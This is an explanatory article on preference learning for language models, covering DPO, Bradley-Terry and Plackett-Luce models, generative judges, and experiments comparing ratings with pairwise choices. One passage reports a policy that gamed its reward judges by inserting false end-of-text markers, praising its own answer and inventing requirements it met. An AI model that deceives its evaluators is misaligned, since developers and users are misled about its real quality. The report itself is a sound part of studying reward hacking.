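| | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.20 | −0.73 | 0.47 |
| B | −0.69 | −2.53 | −1.83 |

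Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. After training, the gap between the rewards is 2.30, the predicted preference is 0.91 and the loss is 0.10. The gradient also shrinks, because DPO multiplies each update by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, the predicted probability of the wrong choice, which here falls from 0.50 to 0.09. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

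Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. These results showed that the simpler method could compete with PPO, but the models had at most about 6 billion parameters, so DPO might not always do better.

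### What a pair leaves out

The standard loss uses only which response the annotator preferred. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators record their confidence on nine levels, but hesitant and emphatic choices counted equally in training the reward model. Dropping the low-confidence labels generally made the reward model less accurate. Some later losses use the strength of a preference to weight the pair or to require a larger gap between the two responses' scores.

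A pair also doesn't show whether either response is good, but this matters less for DPO than one might expect. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used DPO to train one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems written by another. The trained model's average score was 57.26% when the pairs ranked a right answer above a wrong one, 57.09% when both answers were wrong, and 56.63% when a wrong answer was ranked above a right one. These scores differ by less than a point, so the correctness of the final answer explains little of what the model learned. A developer who wants correct answers may need a signal that checks for them.

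The choice also doesn't show which part of the response decided it, and pooling annotators' choices hides their reasons further. If half of the annotators like to see working and half want a bare price, A and C ("8 euros") each win half the time, as if everybody had tossed a coin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that such groups can't be identified from pairs alone, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

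### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios. It can fall while both responses become less likely, provided the loser drops further. In the pen example, these two policies have the same loss:

| | A | B | C | Gap in implicit reward | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.69 |
| First policy | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 2.30 | 0.10 |
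| Second policy | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 2.30 | 0.10 |

A and B are identical up to the last digit, so the probability of the shared working cancels in the loss. Under both policies, "8" is six times as likely as "6" after "4 × 2 =". The second policy has almost stopped showing its working, and the loss on this pair does not penalize that.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they found it even with one-word answers. They used DPO to train models on a single prompt at a time, with each prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

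In their explanation, a model computes a vector for the text so far, and each token has a vector of its own. The more closely the two align, the more likely the token is. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. Suppose the vectors have a single dimension running from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −1.2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. If "No" is the winner and "Never" the loser, the difference is +0.2, which points towards agreement. Adding 0.2 to the text's vector raises the score of "Yes" by 0.2 and lowers "No" by 0.2 and "Never" by 0.24. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but the model is now more likely to agree.

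The same thing can happen with whole responses if the model represents them similarly. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose responses had the most similar internal representations prevented this, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly raises the chosen response's probability. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fall sharply on test data as well as training data. The fall can be harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as from "Yes" to "yes".

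*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the problem to a part of the DPO loss that covers too few responses. If $u = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)$ is the gap, the loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$-\log \sigma(u) = \underbrace{-\tfrac{1}{2}\hat r(x,y_w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat r(x,y_l)}_{\text{feedback}} \;+\; \underbrace{R(u)}_{\text{regulariser}}, \qquad R(u) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(u) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-u)$$

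The first part raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. The second part, the regulariser, is smallest when $u = 0$, so it restrains the policy by pulling the two implicit rewards together. The full theoretical loss applies the regulariser to all pairs of possible responses, which links each response's implicit reward to those of all the others. In practice, DPO computes it only for the labelled pairs, so the probabilities of both responses in a pair can fall together.

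The repaired method, PRO, restores the missing comparisons without listing every response. It groups all the unlabelled responses into one "hyper response", shown as C in the table, which has whatever probability remains after the labelled responses. Comparing A with C adds a penalty $R$ of 0.71 under the first policy and 1.62 under the second. Comparing B with C adds 1.38 and 2.73. The two policies therefore no longer have the same loss. It is higher for the second, which has shifted probability away from A.

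The split also lets developers use the method with other kinds of feedback. Each response enters the first part separately, with a weight of +½ or −½, so a developer can substitute weights from yes-or-no labels or numerical ratings. PRO did better than existing methods on pair-wise, binary and scalar feedback, and the experiments included binary data with an extreme imbalance between the two labels. Being able to train on ratings directly removes one reason for converting them to pairs first, as HelpSteer2's developers did for DPO. PRO doesn't fix bad labels, since a regulariser can only limit how far they move the policy.

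### Is Bradley-Terry necessary?

No set of scores can reproduce a circular preference. If annotators always prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, and each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. It therefore predicts that annotators will choose either response in a pair with 50% probability, even though they always chose the same one. Such cycles can arise when a different quality decides each comparison.

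Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training in such cases finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. When the model is wrong, the scores therefore depend on which pairs are collected. The three researchers also show that the model fits if the winners and losers for each prompt come from two independent sources. A developer can arrange this by having one model write good responses and another write bad ones. The score then measures how much more likely a response is to come from the good source than from the bad one, so its usefulness depends on how the sources differ.

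*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) raises a more practical challenge, that each response in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in only one comparison. Chatbot rankings suit Bradley-Terry because each chatbot is compared many times. One such ranking covered 130 models with more than 1.7 million comparisons. Reward-model training still works because a neural network scores responses from their features, so a comparison between two responses also informs the scores of similar ones.

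Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to select the best response needs only to put responses in the right order. Their alternative to the Bradley-Terry model labels each pair's winner 1 and its loser 0, then trains an ordinary classifier on the individual responses. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using existing reward models in place of annotators. Each trained model had to pick the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

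Human labels may often be noisier than that. Stiennon and colleagues' annotators disagreed on 28% of pairs, although some of those disagreements may reflect differences in taste rather than errors. The argument from order is also weaker for reinforcement learning than for picking the best of 500. In the KL-penalised objective, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the size of the gaps between rewards matters as well as the order of the rewards.

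Sun and colleagues also compared responses to different prompts. This improved their reward models, most of all when responses to the same prompt were too similar. Such comparisons can also show how scores for different prompts relate, which comparisons within a single prompt cannot. Their annotators were simulated, though, and people may find it odd to judge whether a summary of one post is better than a summary of another.

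### Judges that write before they choose

Many recent pair-wise judges are generative reward models, which write out reasoning before giving a verdict. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which requires the judge to write a concise critique comparing two responses on whatever criteria matter for the question, then give a single letter, A or B. The prompt has no option for a tie.

Developers commonly train such judges by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the letter matches the annotator's choice and 0 if it doesn't. A judge that guesses is right half the time, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that correct verdicts don't always come with sound critiques. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) instead keeps the older loss, based on the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the annotators' choices, and uses it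 to train both the judge's reasoning and its verdict. The judge reasons about each response separately and ends with a one-word verdict such as "Yes".

To use a pair-wise judge in GRPO, a developer needs a number for each response. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used each response's win rate against the others in its group. If the judge prefers A to C and both to B, then A earns 1, C earns 0.5 and B earns 0. The number of comparisons rises quickly with group size. Eight responses need only eight point-wise scores, but they make 28 pairs. Training with a pair-wise judge took about six times as long as with a point-wise one.

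A larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the labels for training the judges and later evaluated the policies. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 94.8% of pairs, against 90.0% for a judge that answered immediately. The difference was only 4.8 points, but the policy trained with the immediate judge learned to exploit it and did badly in gpt-oss-120b's evaluation, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge did very well. The latter policy also scored 90.8%, close to OpenAI's o3, on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which another model picks the better response.

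It did so largely by deceiving the judges. The policy wrote false end-of-text markers, praised its own answer, and invented extra requirements that its answer met. Pair-wise comparison did not prevent this. Inventing requirements works particularly well on a judge that sees two responses, because the judge may mark down the other response for missing them.

### Where pairs fit

Pairs suit qualities that people recognise more easily than they can measure, such as the style of a story or the tone of a reply. *UniCreative* (2026) uses pairs for creative writing because a score like 8 out of 10 means little without a fixed reference. Pairs can also help when the judge is weak. In *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026), small models were close to guessing when they scored one response at a time, but were more reliable when they compared two.

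DPO makes pairs attractive to developers who already have a collection of comparisons or lack the resources to sample from the policy throughout training, but they need to choose the pairs carefully. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open family of models, reports that the candidate responses had become so uniformly good that the model could not learn much from comparing them. The team deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected responses, and the new pairs worked significantly better than the preference data for the previous Olmo.

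## The same responses rated and compared: two experiments

Developers who turn ratings into pairs, as HelpSteer2's developers did for DPO, assume that people who rate response A above response B would also choose A over B. Two research teams checked this by collecting both ratings and choices on the same responses. One found that the two matched on only 41% of pairs, while the other found a correlation of 0.90 between them.

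### Separate groups of raters and choosers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared them in pairs. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if GPT-3.5's choice changed.

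Bansal and colleagues hired 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge 500 of the pairs. Half rated single responses, and the other half chose between two responses or marked them as equal. Four people judged each item. The researchers combined three of the four labels, averaging and rounding the ratings and taking a majority vote on the choices. The table gives percentages of the 500 pairs.

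| | Chose "equal" | Chose response 1 | Chose response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated equal | **13.3** | 12.4 | 15.1 | 40.8 |
| Rated response 1 higher | 8.2 | **13.1** | 7.8 | 29.1 |
| Rated response 2 higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | **14.2** | 30.0 |
| Total | 30.9 | 32.0 | 37.1 | |

The two formats match in the bold cells, which add up to 40.6% of pairs. Random labels in the same proportions would match on about 33%. GPT-3.5's ratings and choices matched on 42.0% of about 42,000 pairs.

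Most of the mismatches are of the less serious kind, in which one format gives a tie and the other a winner. These make up 45.0% of all pairs, while reversals, in which the formats pick opposite winners, make up 14.2% (7.8% plus 6.4%). Both formats pick a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and they pick the same one in about 66% of these (27.3/41.5), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

People also disagreed a lot within one format. When Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's choices with the majority of the other three, they agreed 62.7% of the time, counting cases where one side chose a tie and the other a winner as half an agreement. By the same rule, the ratings and choices in the table agree 63.1% of the time (40.6 plus half of 45.0). The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the table pools several people's labels on both sides, which should raise agreement. Still, much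 of the conflict between formats could be ordinary disagreement between people about responses of similar quality. Consistent with this, where both formats picked a winner, the average gap in ratings was smaller when they disagreed (1.28 points) than when they agreed (1.58).

Some reversals seem to come from the format. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that used the word "peeling" and named PersonX and PersonY only once each. The first response was a plain question that gave away its answer. The second was a rambling story about two people, an orange and a sip of juice. Two of the three people who compared them chose the story, and one called the plain question "kind of boring in comparison". The raters, who saw one response at a time, gave the plain question a 4 and the story a 2, because the story broke nearly every rule in the instruction. They could judge a response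 only against the instruction, while the people comparing the two could also judge it against the other response.

### Each format favours the model trained on it

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Human evaluators compared the selected responses with answers from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

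| How people evaluated the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing between two answers | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating each answer | +5.0 | +4.3 |

With 553 instructions, the difference in the second row is too small to mean much. But the large advantage of training on choices disappears when people rate the answers instead of comparing them.

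The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5 evaluated the answers and the researchers used a different reward model. Training on ratings beat training on comparisons by 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated the answers, but lost by 43.9% to 47.3% when it compared them. GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so its evaluations may partly reflect habits the models learned from those labels. The pattern remained when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings to pairs and used the same loss for both, so the loss function doesn't explain it. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons may therefore measure a bigger improvement than users notice, since users mostly read one answer at a time.

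### The same annotators rate and then choose

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) uses comparisons that annotators made while rating the HelpSteer2 responses. After rating both responses to a prompt, each annotator chose one of seven options: either response could be slightly better, better or much better than the other, or neither was valid. The researchers left out an option for a tie because they wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. They instructed annotators to prefer the shorter response if the two seemed otherwise equal.

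The labels run from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues took the three most similar labels for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs in which even these three labels were more than 2 points apart. Another 22% rounded to zero, as −1, −1 and +1 would, and were also left out of training, leaving 7,118 pairs. Weighted kappa, the measure of agreement used for the original ratings, was 0.489 for the raw labels, 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second. As with the ratings, agreement rose partly because the filters removed disagreements.

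The combined preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings, but annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Two responses can both deserve a 3 even though one is better, so direct comparisons capture differences that are lost when preferences are derived from ratings.

### Three ways to use a preference's strength

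Let $\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ be the gap between the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses, and let $m$ be the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. Wang and colleagues compared three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regular}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

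The regular Bradley-Terry loss doesn't use the strength of a preference. The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, pushes the two responses' scores further apart when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss, introduced by Wang and colleagues, counts a "much better" pair as if it appeared three times in the data.

| Predicted gap $\Delta$ | Strength $m$ | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
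| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The gradient of each loss with respect to the gap has magnitude $\sigma(-\Delta)$ for the regular loss, $\sigma(m-\Delta)$ for the margin loss and $m\,\sigma(-\Delta)$ for the scaled loss. In the last row, where the model gets a strong preference badly wrong, these are 0.95, 1.00 and 2.86. The margin loss's gradient can never exceed 1, so it is barely larger for this mistake than for a smaller one. A larger share of its total gradient comes from pairs that the model already has in the right order, such as the one in the first row, where its gradient is 0.50 and the scaled loss's is 0.14.

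Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and tested them on RewardBench.

| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best trained on comparisons scored almost the same, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either format. Training on ratings first and comparisons second helped, but the reverse order gave only 92.2. When Wang and colleagues instead used ratings converted to pairs in the second stage, the score was 92.9, no better than regression alone, so the direct comparisons must have added something that the ratings didn't contain. Direct comparisons were also better for training a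 policy. On the original Arena-Hard benchmark, a policy trained on them with DPO scored 52.8, against 47.7 for one trained on converted ratings.

With one more adjustment to its weights, the combined model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024. Those scores are now dated, and a harder benchmark, RewardBench 2, came out in 2025. NVIDIA released a larger preference dataset, HelpSteer3, the same year, and later trained Nemotron 3 Nano using a generative reward model, which writes before it judges. In the 2024 experiments, models that wrote before judging had done worse. They learned to imitate the annotators' written justifications and then choose a response, without reinforcement learning, and scored only 88.1 on RewardBench.

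### Why one study found conflict and the other agreement

| | Bansal and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Different people rated and chose | The same people did both |
| In view while rating | One response | Both responses |
| Combining labels | Three labels per item | The three most similar labels; widely split pairs dropped |
| Ties | Annotators could choose "equal" | No tie option; zeros arose from averaging |
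| Measure of agreement | Exact match | Correlation |

Part of the contrast comes from the measures used. If two responses have equal ratings but annotators slightly prefer one, an exact-match count treats the pair as a mismatch, while a correlation hardly changes. Bansal and colleagues' measure would count the 45.5% of equally rated pairs with a consistent preference as mismatches.

HelpSteer2's setup also made consistent judgements likely. An annotator who has just rated two responses 4 and 2 is unlikely to prefer the one rated 2. Personal taste affects both judgements in the same way, and the filters remove many of the pairs on which tastes differ. On Mechanical Turk, separate groups rated and compared the responses, so a difference in taste between the groups looks like a difference between formats. The responses probably mattered too, because Bansal and colleagues' pairs all came from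 one small model and may have been closer in quality than HelpSteer2's. A preference between two responses is easier to reverse when they are close in quality.

Using different people can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 was also inconsistent. Bansal and colleagues tried a third format, in which the annotator saw both responses and scored each one. These scores ordered the responses differently from the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as direct choices did. This suggests that seeing the other response matters more than whether the annotator scores the responses or chooses between them, although some of the mismatch would presumably appear if people rated everything twice.

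Neither experiment isolates the effect of format. To do that, the same people would have to judge the same responses in both formats, some time apart, and repeat one format to measure how consistent their judgments are when the format doesn't change. Until someone does this, the 0.90 is best read as what a careful project can achieve when annotators rate and compare in one sitting, not as evidence that separately collected ratings can replace comparisons.

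### What distracts a model judge

Comparing two responses side by side can draw a judge's attention to style over substance. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four open models judge pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. Another model then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, under instructions to keep the facts and any mistakes unchanged. The judges' preference changed in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers again, but in only about 9% when they scored each answer separately.

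In a second test, a program had confirmed that both answers followed all of a prompt's formatting rules. The judges had to assess only formatting, so the right verdict was a tie. When they scored each answer separately, the two scores were equal in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. When they compared the answers directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although their instructions offered that option.

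Scores are therefore steady partly because they are coarse. A judge that gives almost every response the same score can't be swayed by a change of tone, but it may also miss a small real improvement. Coarseness isn't the only reason. When Tripathi and colleagues paired a good answer with an assertive one that broke a formatting rule, comparisons became much less accurate, while the accuracy of scores held up.

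This seems to conflict with *To Reason or to Fabricate*, which found small models more reliable when they compared responses than when they scored them. Both findings can be true, because comparing responses makes every difference easier to notice, including differences that shouldn't affect the judgment. Tripathi and colleagues' judges also answered without writing out their reasoning, and judges that check each criterion in turn may be less affected by those differences.

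### When comparing beats scoring

Shah, Parekh and colleagues compared the two formats well before chatbots, in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). They gave Mechanical Turk workers seven tasks, including estimating the areas of circles, guessing ages from photographs and rating advertising taglines, and randomly assigned each worker to give numbers or make comparisons. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors, or the disagreements between workers if a task had no right answer. Direct comparisons did better on all seven tasks and took less time. For circles, the error rate was 6% with direct comparisons and 18% with converted numbers.

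If people compared two things by scoring each in their heads and subtracting, the error rates should have been similar. The result suggests that comparing is a different and often easier mental task. A later paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), gives somewhat different figures for the same seven tasks. The error for distances between cities, after conversion from numbers, is 20% instead of 46%. For taglines, the error is slightly higher for comparisons than for numbers, at 44% against 42%. Judging taglines is probably the task most like judging a model's writing, so the case for using comparisons to judge writing is weaker than the original results suggest.

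Lower noise doesn't settle the matter, because a comparison also carries less information than a number. Shah and colleagues analysed this trade-off with a simple model in which each of $d$ items has a hidden quality. A score is that quality plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison reveals only which of two items seems better after noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$. With $n$ judgements spread evenly over the items, the best possible method has a worst-case squared error per item of

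$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}, \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: at most } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\cdot\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a number below 1/4 that shrinks as the range of possible qualities grows relative to the noise. Since $d$ and $n$ enter both formulas in the same way, collecting more judgements doesn't change which format is better. Shah and colleagues therefore advise developers to try both formats on a few items with known answers, measure the noise and choose accordingly.

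The theorem only roughly indicates when comparisons are better than scores. As $\kappa$ is below 1/4, the factor $5/\kappa^2$ is above 80, so comparisons are guaranteed to do better only if their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores. The lower bound for comparisons is so much smaller that the theorem leaves a wide range of cases undecided. In the experiments, with judgements from five workers, comparisons had about half the squared error of scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330). Scores did very slightly better at counting spelling mistakes, where the two formats were about equally noisy.

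### What choices can't settle

All this assumes that the aim is to estimate each item's quality. But a developer has to choose between whole models, and Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can always find the best model from comparisons alone, however many it has.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose Model 1 recommends the right dose of sodium bicarbonate but answers the pen question with just "8 euros", while Model 2 recommends four times the right dose but shows its working on the pen question. A hospital would want Model 1, and a company building an arithmetic tutor might want Model 2. But the hospital and the company both prefer the right dose to the wrong one and the full working to the bare price, so they make the same choice on each prompt. An algorithm given only those choices must return the same model to both,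 so one of them gets the model it didn't want.

Bradley-Terry scores don't solve this, even though they have sizes as well as an order, because the sizes come from how reliably people choose one response over another. Nearly everybody would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

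Whitfill and Slocum instead asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. If $w$ is the amount for moving from $y$ to $y'$, their version of DPO trains the gap between the implicit rewards to match it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\hat r(x,y') - \hat r(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgements, with no money changing hands. They reported that naming an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. In a small test with models that differed on only three prompts, the new method selected the annotator's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO.

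The evidence from full training runs is weaker. The win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, which is still very low. On new pairs, the new method ranked the annotators' choice higher 51.6% of the time and DPO did so 51.1% of the time, both close to chance. Weighting the pairs by the amounts annotators named widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. The new method did worse than DPO on pairs that differed mainly in style, as expected if it had sacrificed style for substance.

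Ordinary ratings have the same gap, so the theorem is not an argument for them. A 4 for the pen question and a 4 for the dose question count equally, although the dose matters far more. The preference strengths in HelpSteer2-Preference don't fill the gap either, because under its guidelines a correct answer is "much better" than an incorrect one whether the question is about a pen or a dose. Developers can set priorities themselves by giving some prompts more weight or including more of them in training, but they can't learn from the annotators' choices what those priorities should be.

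## List-wise feedback: InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine responses

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a family of models that was the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The training code then split each ranking into pairs, so the reward model learned from pairwise comparisons. Later methods use more of the information in each ranking.

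### One prompt, many responses

The reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts. Most came from customers trying earlier versions of the models, and the annotators wrote the rest. Annotators first rated each response individually from 1 to 7 for quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the responses from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged them to mark ties when responses seemed equally good, and left the tied pairs out of training.

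InstructGPT used rankings to collect comparisons faster. Annotators have to read a prompt before they can judge any response to it, and some prompts contain a whole article to summarise. With a ranking, they read the prompt once for up to nine responses. A ranking of $K$ responses also gives the winner of each of the $K(K-1)/2$ possible pairs.

| | $K = 4$ | $K = 9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to read for one ranking | 4 | 9 |
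| Pairs the ranking gives | 6 | 36 |
| Responses to read if each pair is a separate task | 12 | 72 |
| Possible orders | 24 | 362,880 |

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses contain less information than 36 separate judgements would, because some pairs follow from others. If an annotator ranks A above C and C above B, then A must rank above B. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and specifying one of those orders takes about as much information as 18 or 19 yes-or-no answers, so about half of the 36 pairs are redundant.

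### Why the pairs stay together

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. It fitted the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass could train the model on the same response eight times.

They solved this by treating all the pairs from one ranking as a single batch element, with the average loss

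$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sum runs over every pair in the ranking, with $y_w$ the higher-ranked response and $y_l$ the lower. For a ranking of nine, the model scores each response once, and the code computes all 36 differences from those scores. This takes much less computation than processing the pairs separately, and the reward model became much more accurate on new comparisons. Without the averaging, as Lambert points out, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss. A ranking of nine would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

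In a ranking of nine responses, all eight comparisons involving the top response push its score up, and all eight involving the bottom response push its score down. The fifth response wins four comparisons and loses four, so the pushes on its score partly cancel.

Reward models predicted the choices of the annotators whose rankings they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of annotators held out of training 69.6% of the time. Annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. That result reflects the whole training process, so it doesn't show whether rankings work better than separately collected pairs.

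### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce, gives a probability to the ranking as a whole. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P\big(y_{(1)} \succ y_{(2)} \succ \dots \succ y_{(K)} \mid x\big) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,\,y_{(j)})}}$$

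Here $y_{(1)}$ is the top response and $y_{(K)}$ the bottom one. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

In the pen question, suppose that A (the right answer with working) has a score of 2, C (the right answer alone) has 1 and B (the wrong answer) has 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probability of ranking A over C over B is

$$\frac{7.39}{7.39 + 2.72 + 1} \times \frac{2.72}{2.72 + 1} = 0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486$$

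Splitting the ranking into pairs gives three Bradley-Terry probabilities, for A over C, A over B and C over B. Their product is $0.731 \times 0.881 \times 0.731 = 0.471$, slightly lower than the Plackett-Luce probability. The product is lower because it treats the three comparisons as independent, which leaves a 12.7% chance that they form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so the products for the six possible orders add up to only 87.3%, while the Plackett-Luce probabilities add up to 100%.

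The Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry models give the same probability for any single pair. A ranks above B in three of the six orders, and the Plackett-Luce probabilities of those orders add up to 0.881, which is also the Bradley-Terry probability that A is preferred to B. Splitting a ranking into pairs therefore doesn't bias the scores, but it uses the data less efficiently.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, if annotators' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, fitting whole rankings and splitting them into pairs both recover the true scores given enough data. It also proves that, with enough rankings, fitting them whole gives a smaller error than splitting the same rankings into pairs. In simulations with up to 500 rankings, this advantage was larger for rankings of nine responses than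 for rankings of four.

The proof assumes that a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas a real reward model usually learns its features too. It also describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. With limited data, the error bound Zhu and colleagues proved is worse for whole rankings than for pairs, though they think this is because their analysis is loose.

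### LiPO: weighting pairs by rank

Policies can also learn from lists without a separate reward model in the training loop. An early method, *RRHF* (2023), penalises the policy when its likelihoods disagree with the ranking, for example when B is more likely than A but A ranks higher. It starts from a list but treats each pair independently. Another option is to put DPO's implicit rewards into the Plackett-Luce formula.

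Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, took a different loss from research on search engines, where some ranking errors matter more than others. A useless page at the top of the results does more harm than a wrong order further down. Their loss is the DPO loss on every pair in the list, multiplied by a weight $\Delta_{ij}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij} \log \sigma(\hat r_i - \hat r_j), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

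Each response has a quality label $\psi$ between 0 and 1 and an implicit reward $\hat r$. Its rank by implicit reward under the current policy is $\tau$. A pair's weight is large when the two labels are far apart and when swapping the responses would change what is near the top of the ranking.

Each response's label is its average probability of winning against the responses in the list, including itself, where the probability is a half. The scores of 2, 1 and 0 above give labels of about 0.70 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.30 for B. Suppose the policy currently ranks B first, A second and C third.

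| Pair | Difference in quality | Difference in position | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.148 |
| C over B | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.093 |
| A over C | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.028 |

The preference for A over B has about five times the weight of the preference for A over C, so training concentrates on moving B down. The weights change as the policy's ranking changes.

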